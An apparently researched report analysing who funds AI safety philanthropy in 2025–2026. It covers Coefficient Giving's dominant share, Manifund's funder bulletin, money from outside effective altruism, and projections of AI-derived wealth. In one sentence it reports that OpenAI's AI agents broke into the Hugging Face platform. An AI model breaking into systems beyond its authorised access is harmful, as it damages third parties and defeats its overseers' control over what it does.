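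One reason to think the new name changed nothing is that Good Ventures supplied 78% of the money in 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz had about $21 billion left late that year, according to Forbes India's estimates of his personal fortune and their foundation. Gertler also wrote on the forum that the organisation's relationship with effective altruism had not changed, and that it would go on funding the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar groups. None of the replies disputed this. Most were about whether the name was too mathematical or how to shorten it, and one commenter argued that people would soon care far more about what the organisation does than what it is called.

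The press also continued to link the organisation to effective altruism. Vox described Open Philanthropy as "inescapably associated" with the movement, and Smith wrote in 2026 that its founders and many early employees had been sympathetic to it. The organisation still chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, a framework common among effective altruists. Donors who join its funds therefore support causes chosen by those criteria.

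Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label", but Good Ventures still has documented ties to effective altruism, so its money counts as EA-linked.

Tuna gave stronger evidence that the description is becoming less accurate when she told the Associated Press that most of Coefficient Giving's funding partners are not part of the effective altruism community. Gertler added that partners can choose which funds to support, so the division of money between causes may differ from what the staff would think best, and that the organisation accepts this. People outside the movement therefore have some influence over where the money goes. But Tuna was counting partners, not dollars, across all causes. Since most of the outside money had gone to global health, her statement is weak evidence about the AI donors.

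The table shows how both arguments apply to a hypothetical field with $100 million in funding. Good Ventures gives $50 million through Coefficient Giving, other donors give $10 million on its advice, and funders without EA ties give the remaining $40 million.

| How the compiler treats the advised $10 million | EA-linked money ($ million) | Total ($ million) | EA-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies it by donor; the donors have no EA ties | 50 | 100 | 50% |
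| Classifies it by donor; the donors have EA ties | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Treats Coefficient Giving as the grantmaker | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Misses it, because the donors publish nothing | 50 | 90 | 56% |

The third treatment suits a pooled fund, where Coefficient Giving's staff choose the recipients. It does not suit most of the AI money, because an advised donor makes the final decision and so is both donor and grantmaker. The estimate for AI safety therefore depends on who the donors are.

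Many of the likely new donors have ties to effective altruism. All seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026. One co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote in 2019 that he identified as an effective altruist, and Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, now works at the company. Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement, so anyone estimating the EA-linked share would have to classify the donors one by one. An AI safety gift from someone like Mann would lower Good Ventures' share of the field's funding but could raise the EA-linked share.

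## 2025 and 2026: the latest totals and the largest funder's part in them

Coefficient Giving was still the largest funder of AI safety in autumn 2026, despite the arrival of new donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. By its figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. Manifund's staff wrote the bulletin for grant applicants, donors and people who want to work in grantmaking, and they call many of its numbers best guesses.

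| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Source of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in old hiring materials |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of its own plan |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
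| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Organisers' forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | €50 million pledge over three to seven years |
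| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations so far, scaled up to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the LTFF) | 1.2 | 4 | Money left in the LTFF |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The bulletin has no totals, so the last row is the sum of each column.

Several of these funders are new or have been renamed. Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit that works on the misuse of AI, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for AI safety work in Asia and Europe. BlueDot Impact trains people to work in AI safety and began making grants on a large scale in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a Berlin foundation that the technology investor Jan Beckers started with his sister.

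Some of the larger 2026 figures measure something other than AI safety grants. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its work, including animal welfare. Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August and planned to reach about $100 million by December, but it aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so some of its 2026 figure may be money raised but not yet granted. The OpenAI Foundation estimate starts from more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June.

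### Coefficient Giving's share in 2025

Manifund's staff got the $409 million by adding up the 2025 grants on two pages of Coefficient Giving's website. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund lists 43 worth $85.0 million.

Not all of the $85.0 million is for AI safety, because the second fund's page, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, also lists academic research and career support on other risks, such as pandemics.

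The lists are also incomplete. Berger wrote in his annual letter that Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024 (Coefficient Giving). That is more grants than the AI fund lists for all its work that year, so Coefficient Giving must have left some unpublished, dated them to another year or filed them elsewhere.

The organisation's own total avoids some of these problems. Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. The other funders in the table gave $157 million between them, which produces three versions of the share:

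| Figure used for Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grants of both funds | 409 | 566 | 72% |
| Its own statement | 351 | 508 | 69% |
| Published grants of the AI fund only | 324 | 481 | 67% |

The middle row is probably the best estimate, because it includes unpublished grants without counting all of the second fund. It may still be low, since the organisation does not mention AI policy, which it also funds, in its description of the $351 million.

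Adding funders that the table leaves out would lower Coefficient Giving's share. The Future of Life Institute's accounts show $26.7 million in grants for 2025, though its grants page lists only $7.1 million. Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Counting $26.7 million for the institute and $30 million for Astralis, as if all of it went to AI safety in 2025, would reduce the share from 69% to 62%. Funders missing from the table would have had to give $194 million (351 − 157) to bring the share down to half.

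Some of the 2025 money has been promised but not yet paid. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) among its main supporters. SFF recommended $919,000, but $719,000 of that was a matching pledge, so SFF could end up paying FAR.AI as little as $200,000.

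### Comparison with 2023 and 2024

Coefficient Giving also reported that it committed $168 million in 2024, a figure missing from the earlier counts. This is more than three times the roughly $50 million it had reported for technical research alone. The table below repeats McAleese's 2023 figures for three funds and extends his count to 2024 and 2025. The added rows use Coefficient Giving's own totals, the annual totals on SFF's homepage and, for the LTFF in 2024, an assumed $5 million.

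| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving ($ million) | SFF ($ million) | LTFF ($ million) | Share of the largest funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46 | 30 | 4.3 | 57% |
| 2024 | 168 | 41 | 5 | 79% |
| 2025 | 351 | 35 | 1.2 | 91% |

Part of the jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from a change in method, because McAleese took the $46 million from a public database, while the later figures include unpublished grants. The rise from 79% to 91% is more reliable, because both years use the same sources except for the small LTFF figure. Coefficient Giving doubled its giving while SFF and the LTFF gave less.

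The largest funder accounts for 69% of the full 2025 table. Counting only the funds on McAleese's list would make the field appear to depend almost entirely on one grantmaker, because that list leaves out Longview, Macroscopic and other funders that had become important.

The $168 million is hard to reconcile with the claim that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic AI safety funding in 2024. It is only 22% to 37% of the total implied by Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy, which is $450 million to $750 million. Either that comparison was based on a much wider definition of the field, or the $168 million omits a large part of what the organisation gave.

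### How the 2025 figure moved

An August 2026 copy of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving at $400 million from 226 grants. By November the figure was $409 million from 232 grants. A rise is unsurprising because grantmakers often publish late, but the 2025 total for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in the two weeks to 1 October. Manifund's staff concluded that Coefficient Giving was changing the dates or categories of some grants as well as adding new ones.

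If the AI fund's 2025 total was already $324.3 million, the two funds totaled $421 million before the drop, and Coefficient Giving's share was 73%, less than one percentage point higher than in November. But the $12 million that disappeared from the 2025 list is more than Manifund and the LTFF gave in the whole year.

Smaller funders' records change too. Seven back-dated grants raised the LTFF's recorded giving for 2026 from $0.3 million to $0.69 million within two weeks. EA Funds' payout chart shows $1.52 million for the same year. Across all years, the fund's public database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million.

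### Resolution and the grants missing from the database

The public lists for 2026 are much less complete. By mid-October, the two funds had listed 88 grants worth $286.9 million. But Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant does not appear in the lists. In July 2026 the nonprofit Resolution announced the $160 million grant. Resolution was founded the previous month, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, plans to do rigorous alignment research with help from AI systems. The grant is slightly larger than the $157 million that all the other funders in the table together gave in 2025.

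According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of Resolution's grant is a base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, so a count of commitments could include money that Resolution never receives. Resolution will also pass a small part of the base grant to other researchers, so a total could include those dollars twice. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first, but Resolution's staff hope to raise money from several sources once they have results.

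The bulletin names two other missing grants. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is to receive $10 million to start an institute. With Resolution's, these grants total at least $240 million, about as much as all the grants the AI fund lists for 2026 ($240.6 million). Adding them to the two funds' lists gives about $527 million, roughly $473 million less than the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

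A further gap may come from investments. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff announced that they and Good Ventures would, by default, give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, so that their AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest. They expect these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Anyone sorting grants by recipient would count the donated shares as malaria funding, although the original investments paid for work on AI or biosecurity.

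### What the 54% for 2026 depends on

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is a forecast, and its plans changed during the year. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because he preferred to build organisations that could absorb more money later. By September, his colleagues expected to commit nearly three times the 2025 amount.

Coefficient Giving's staff gave two main reasons. Many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and the staff expect a wave of new philanthropic money. They want organisations to grow before it arrives so that the field is ready to use it. If the money does arrive, Coefficient Giving's share could fall even if its own giving keeps rising.

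Forecasts for other funders were no steadier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund originally estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20 million to $40 million in total, but its main round alone reached $63 million. Between August and November, the bulletin's figure for Lightcone Commons rose from $20 million to $45 million, and its figure for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million. The Longview figure fell after Manifund's staff stopped extrapolating from half a year's growth and instead used the target in Longview's hiring materials, which Longview has since taken down.

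| How the compiler treats 2026 | Coefficient Giving ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the November table | 1,000 | 1,852 | 54% |
| Uses the August figure for Longview | 1,000 | 2,002 | 50% |
| Leaves out the OpenAI Foundation | 1,000 | 1,602 | 62% |
| Spreads two multi-year grants over their terms | 920 | 1,772 | 52% |
| Uses only Coefficient Giving's published grants | 287 | 1,139 | 25% |

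The fourth row spreads the Redwood grant over two years and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, over three. This lowers the 2026 total by about $80 million. A full correction would also add the share of earlier years' grants that falls in 2026.

The last row is misleading because it compares an incomplete list from one funder with full-year forecasts for the others. Someone who relied on public databases would wrongly conclude that the largest funder had lost most of its importance in a year when it nearly tripled its giving.

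### One donor in several rows

Some grantmakers in the table share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also gave through SFF and Lightcone Commons in 2026.

Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's 2025 round, which totaled $34.33 million. An unofficial classification of the recipients puts about $29.4 million (86%) in AI, $2.6 million in biosecurity and $2.3 million in everything else, including fertility, longevity and forecasting. The AI figure could range from $28.2 million to $30.6 million because some recipients work on several subjects. SFF's own list supports the biosecurity figure, since it shows $2.25 million going to SecureDNA and SecureBio. Counting only SFF's AI money in the 2025 table would raise Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point.

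In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round, which recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million, almost exactly as much as the year before, and Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million, or 46%. SFF's apparent growth came entirely from Moskovitz, who is also the donor behind the field's largest grantmaker.

His giving may not reflect the same preferences in both places. In SFF's process, each evaluator estimates how useful additional money would be to each applicant. The funder then decides how much to rely on each evaluator, software simulates the resulting grants, and the funder can adjust the final amounts. In 2025, twelve evaluators worked in three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness.

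In 2026, SFF again had twelve evaluators in three tracks. It had estimated $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, but that track's evaluators recommended $31.22 million, about half of the round. An applicant that Coefficient Giving rejects may therefore still receive Moskovitz's money through SFF, but could lose that grant too if he stopped giving altogether.

SFF's totals may still change. Its staff had cut the round's total by about $1.4 million by mid-October, and they withdrew one recommendation because they objected to the researcher's public statements. The figures exclude three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, most of which would fall outside AI safety.

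Lightcone Commons brought Moskovitz back into contact with Oliver Habryka, whose organisation had lost Good Ventures' support in 2024. When Habryka announced the platform in July 2026, his provisional list of donors for the first round included:

- $10 million from Tallinn, if other funders gave as much;
- about $5 million from Moskovitz;
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors;
- about $2 million each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a related group of grantmakers;
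- about $300,000 from two individuals.

These gifts total about $24 million, and Moskovitz's would be 21% of that. The organisers now expect to distribute $45 million but have not published who gave the additional $21 million. Moskovitz's share of the round could be anywhere from 11%, if he gave none of the increase, to 57%, if he gave all of it.

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, Moskovitz's SFF gift and the $5 million for Lightcone Commons together make up 56% of the 2026 table's total. If he supplied all the additional Lightcone money, the figure would be 57%. Both figures are probably slightly too high for what he and Tuna gave, since Coefficient Giving's total may include other donors' money. Classifying the money by donor changes the field-wide figures little, because Coefficient Giving is so large, but it changes SFF's considerably.

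The same dollars can also appear in more than one row. BlueDot funds its grants partly with money from Coefficient Giving, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and the LTFF gave about $2 million through Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient Giving, these overlaps would be about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 total.

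### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, across 20 grants. When EA Funds closed it in August 2026, the departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Several plan to keep making grants through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

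EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and makes early-stage grants for AI safety and governance. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that large donors will need organisations to fund, and that creating these organisations requires small, quick grants, most of which will achieve little. The new fund had published no grants by 1 November.

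The closure barely changes Coefficient Giving's share, but it matters to people who need small grants. BlueDot had made 1,276 small grants worth $9.15 million by November, almost all in 2026, while the LTFF made about 820 grants in nine years. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million in total, of which Coefficient Giving supplied at least $25.6 million (36%). In September Coefficient Giving also transferred its grant programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with money to support it. The LTFF also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, so a newcomer who would once have applied there may still depend indirectly on the same funder.

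### Trace, a database of individual grants

Manifund launched Trace, a database of grants, in August 2026 because its staff kept having to look up who had funded whom, and when. At launch it held $2.8 billion in funding across more than 4,500 grants, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. The oldest records dated from 2003.

Some of Trace's records come from software that regularly copies the grant lists of funders such as Coefficient Giving, SFF and EA Funds. Manifund adds US tax filings, recipients' announcements and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website. Other records come from an older donations database by Vipul Naik, who warned that he had not fully checked his data (Manifund). Trace also includes grants from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, so its total is larger than philanthropic funding alone.

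AI systems assign most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that some may be wrong. The labels matter because the database also includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes, which Manifund collected from the same sources as the AI grants. A wrong label on a $50 million grant could change a year's share by several percentage points.

Trace lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund over its lifetime but identifies individual grants for only 9% of that. Most of the total comes from Manifund's own estimates, entered as lump sums. For 2026, Trace estimates $25 million, while the bulletin, which Manifund also publishes, projects $40 million based on private communications.

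By 1 November, Trace had grown to $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants from more than 800 funders. The roughly 400 new records averaged about $1.75 million each, compared with about $0.62 million for the records at launch. A few very large grants or new lump estimates could explain the difference.

The launch announcement gives no totals by year, so the $2.8 billion does not show how Coefficient Giving's share has changed. Calculating yearly shares from Trace's downloadable records would require checking the cause labels on the largest grants, removing government money and transfers between funders, and deciding whether to keep the lump estimates. Leaving them out would remove much of the money from funders that publish little, which would make Coefficient Giving's share look larger.

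## 2023 to 2026: how much money came from outside effective altruism

In Manifund's table for 2025, Schmidt Sciences is the clearest case of an outside funder, meaning a donor with no documented ties to effective altruism. It gave $10 million to AI safety that year, about 2% of the $508 million total. Several larger outside funders announced money in 2026. The table shows each funder's progress as of 1 November 2026.

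| Funder | Announced | Granted | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million, February 2025 | Just over $10 million to 27 projects by July 2025; 21 more projects in early 2026, cost unknown | Not known |
| Packard Foundation | No programme | $300,000 in 2025; $150,000 in 2026 | Not known |
| Navigation Fund | $20 million a year | Apparently not the announced sum | Not known |
| Humanity AI (ten foundations) | $500 million over five years, October 2025 | Not known | Not known |
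| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, October 2023 | Most of it in 2024 and 2025 | Not known |
| OpenAI's research grants | $10 million, December 2023 | Not known | Not known |
| Mercor | $5 million, September 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| Nvidia | Computing valued at $250 million over five years, October 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million for "AI resilience", June 2026 | No list of grants | Nearly $200 million across all programmes |
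| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years, September 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million for 2026 | Over $30 million in its first 18 months | Not known |

### Private foundations

Schmidt Sciences mainly funds university research. Much of its AI money supports useful applications or faster progress in AI, and less goes to safety. The 27 safety projects received an average of about $370,000 each. A second group of 21 projects, on inference-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works out an answer), followed in early 2026. At the same average, that group would cost about $7.8 million.

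Manifund's staff expect Schmidt Sciences to give $20 million in 2026. Most of what it has yet to award would have to come from three calls for proposals that closed between May and August, on trustworthy AI, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and systems in which several AI agents interact. Schmidt Sciences had planned to decide two of them in the summer but had announced no winners by 1 November, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If the awards slip into 2027, its 2026 total will be nearer $8 million. The call on interacting agents offered up to $10 million, but that includes money from Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, a British government research agency and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

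The Schmidts' money comes from outside effective altruism, but some of the people who advise on how to spend it have worked for effective altruist funders. The advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to run Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Applicants who want a second opinion from Schmidt Sciences may therefore be judged by some of the same people. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

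Traditional foundations have given very little to AI safety in the narrow sense. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce risks from AI. The 2025 grant came from the foundation's "special initiatives" budget and was 0.06% of that year's total. The 2026 grant was half the size, but it came from the foundation's programme on democracy, rights and governance, and the move to a regular programme might suggest a longer commitment.

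The Navigation Fund once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund's staff think this giving never happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. Counting the $20 million would raise the estimated outside share for 2025 from 2% to 6% (30 ÷ 528).

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, made a much larger pledge of $500 million. Packard is also a member. If the members spread the money evenly, it comes to $100 million a year, ten times what Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025. But the pledge covers five priorities, which are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Security is the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. An equal split would give it $20 million a year, some of which would still go to present harms. The rest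 of the money counts as AI safety only in the broad sense.

Foundations outside effective altruism were already funding AI work before ChatGPT, but mostly work that a narrow count of AI safety funding leaves out. In 2017 LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million into a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, alongside eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations. The fund supported research on bias, accountability and AI in the public interest, according to Observer.

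### Company money

The AI Safety Fund combined company money with gifts from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and others. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. The fund named its latest grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding down. If it granted its whole $10 million over 2024 and 2025, it gave about $5 million a year, some of which came from Tallinn.

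OpenAI offered its $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, for research on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. University laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Schmidt or his foundation therefore helped to pay for three separate programmes of about $10 million each between October 2023 and February 2025, so all three outside sources depended partly on one family.

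In 2026 companies began to offer goods and services as well as cash. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised computing valued at $250 million for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers given the same amount in cash might not have bought that much computing. Spread over five years, the pledge comes to $50 million a year, five times what Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025.

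Mercor, which supplies experts to companies that train AI models, offers a smaller mixed package of $5 million. It covers researchers' hours, the cost of using AI models, conference travel and the time of experts on Mercor's platform. Mercor accepts applicants only from the United States and Britain.

By mid-May 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori had donated computing capacity worth $108.3 million to universities and nonprofits, according to Observer. They bought it from CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia is a major investor. These gifts support science and AI research in general, so they do not belong in a count of AI safety money.

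Government money is also mixed with private money. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new organisations. The partners have not published how much each one gave, so anyone counting only philanthropic money has to leave out the whole fund or guess how much of it is philanthropic.

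### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the stake at about $130 billion. In June 2026 the foundation promised to publish a list of its $130 million in AI resilience grants soon, but it had not done so by 1 November.

The foundation divides AI resilience into four areas:

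- defences against biological threats;
- defences against cyberattacks;
- the safety of AI models;
- the effects of AI on young people.

Model safety clearly falls within the narrow sense of AI safety. Work on biological threats and cyberattacks does too when it deals with catastrophic misuse of AI, but a new vaccine platform or better hospital software might not. AI's effects on young people are a present harm. The foundation also regards AI's economic effects as part of the wider resilience agenda, but it is developing that work as a separate programme. If it split the $130 million evenly between the four areas, model safety would receive $32.5 million.

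Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is well above the June figure. It assumes another $120 million in AI safety grants that the foundation has not announced, when its resilience team had three publicly named members and was, in its own words, "still small". The foundation has no application process for AI safety work, so researchers cannot easily tell from their own experience how much it is giving.

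By late September, the foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund's staff cite. The payments were about 27% of the approved sum. At the same rate, the foundation would have paid $35 million of the $130 million for AI resilience. Its goal of more than $1 billion in a year also counts approved agreements, not payments.

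### Two newer European funds

The Astralis Foundation is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation. Its donors live in several countries, and it says none of them dominates. It refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Astralis would supply about 5% of the 2026 total, but working out how much of that comes from outside effective altruism would require a list of its donors and their gifts.

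The GTR AI Safety Fund is easier to classify because the money comes from one known donor, Jan Beckers, who founded the investment firm BIT Capital. His pledge is between €7 million and €17 million a year. The fund supports people and young organisations instead of setting research projects. It covers catastrophic risks such as loss of control over AI, and also AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. Its earlier grantees include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Manifund's profile of the fund mentions no ties between Beckers and effective altruism, so the calculations below treat him as an outside donor. Astralis's homepage quotes him, and if he gives there too, some of his money could appear in both rows.

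### Whether newly persuaded donors have arrived

In summer 2026, the bulletin's compiler said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. The growing prominence of AI had not yet persuaded new donors to give much money to AI safety.

According to Manifund's figures, about 94% of the 2025 funding ($477 million of $508 million) came from funders that existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The other 6% came from Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund, which all started later.

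The older funders account for 74% of the 2026 forecast ($1,368 million of $1,852 million). More than half of the remaining $484 million is estimated to come from the OpenAI Foundation. Another $56 million is from Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact, which are new as grantmakers but rely partly on money from Tallinn, Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving. The other newer funders account for $178 million, or 10% of the total, including $100 million planned by Astralis.

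So the remark holds for the organisations that distribute the money. It is less certain for the donors, because this test misses new donors who take advice from old organisations. Longview's AI safety giving more than doubled in 2025, and some of the philanthropists it advises may have become interested in AI only recently. The same problem applies to the donors Coefficient Giving advises.

Observer's July 2026 survey of wealthy people in AI supports the remark. It lists Moskovitz and Tallinn, both long-standing funders, as examples of donors who fund research on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Other donors put their AI-related money elsewhere. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $14 million to a study of regular cash payments to poorer Americans, and Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan invest in AI for disease research. These donors take AI seriously, but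 most of their giving is based on the assumption that AI's main effects will be economic or scientific.

### The outside share in 2025 and 2026

The 2% for 2025 counts only money from Schmidt Sciences. The table starts from the $508 million total that uses Coefficient Giving's own figure, then adds money from other funders in steps. The assumed amounts for 2025 are $5 million from the AI Safety Fund and $30 million from Astralis. The Astralis amount is almost certainly too high, because it treats the whole of its first $30 million as given that year.

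| Money counted as outside in 2025 | Outside ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences only | 10 | 508 | 2% |
| Adds Packard and the AI Safety Fund | 15.3 | 513.3 | 3% |
| Adds the Future of Life Institute | 42 | 540 | 8% |
| Adds Astralis | 72 | 570 | 13% |

The 8% estimate depends on counting Vitalik Buterin, the institute's largest donor, as an outside donor and all of the institute's grants as AI safety. The better estimate for money that clearly came from outside effective altruism and clearly went to AI safety is 2% to 3%.

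The range for 2026 is wider because it depends mostly on the OpenAI Foundation.

| Money counted as outside in 2026 | Outside ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences and GTR, with the OpenAI Foundation left out entirely | 30 | 1,602 | 2% |
| Adds a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million | 62.5 | 1,634.5 | 4% |
| Adds the whole $130 million | 160 | 1,732 | 9% |
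| Uses Manifund's estimate of $250 million | 280 | 1,852 | 15% |
| Also counts Astralis as outside | 380 | 1,852 | 21% |
| Also adds Nvidia's whole pledge | 630 | 2,102 | 30% |

The most plausible figures are between 4% and 9%. They are based on the sum the OpenAI Foundation described and differ only in how much of it is counted as AI safety in the narrow sense. The 15% figure includes unannounced grants. The 30% figure counts all five years of Nvidia's computing pledge in a year when Nvidia could have delivered computing for less than three months, and it treats a company's pledge as philanthropy. Counting only one year of the pledge ($50 million) would give 23% (430 ÷ 1,902).

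Coefficient Giving's planned increase for 2026 is about $650 million, more than twice the $280 million in that row, so even the 15% would not mean that outside funders had replaced anyone.

### The projected wealth from AI companies

Alexander Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five more Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this figure is a modelled projection and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The projection covers giving to all causes. If 1% of it went to AI safety, the field would gain $400 million a year, about four-fifths of its 2025 total.

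Stan also warned that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies could come to depend on their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds and which OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If donors' wealth is in AI shares, a fall in share prices would leave them with less to give to groups that investigate the companies. Share prices are also likely to fall after a serious accident, when more investigation would be useful.

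Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates how much of the new wealth would reach AI safety. His model starts with the assets from AI fortunes that could go to philanthropy, about $311 billion. It then reduces that figure in steps to account for how much donors can sell, how much they pay out each year and how much they give to AI safety in a strict sense. In the resulting scenario, which he says is not a forecast, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly flat until 2035.

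Almost the entire result comes from two sources. The OpenAI Foundation has the larger pool, $221.5 billion, but gives only $3.17 billion (1.4%) to AI safety each year. Anthropic's founders have $78.3 billion and give $3.68 billion (4.7%). The foundation's part would be 24 times the $130 million it described in June, so the estimate depends on a very large change in its giving. The size of its pool is also uncertain. Olson values the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at $130 billion, based on a company valuation of about $500 billion, while Chuzeville values the same stake at $221.5 billion, based on $852 billion.

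Chuzeville's model starts from too low a figure. He puts all AI safety philanthropy in 2025 at $0.22 billion, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year. Manifund's forecast for 2026, $1.85 billion, is more than four times his figure for 2027. Starting from that forecast, the rise to $6.84 billion would be 3.7-fold, not the 16.7-fold he reports.

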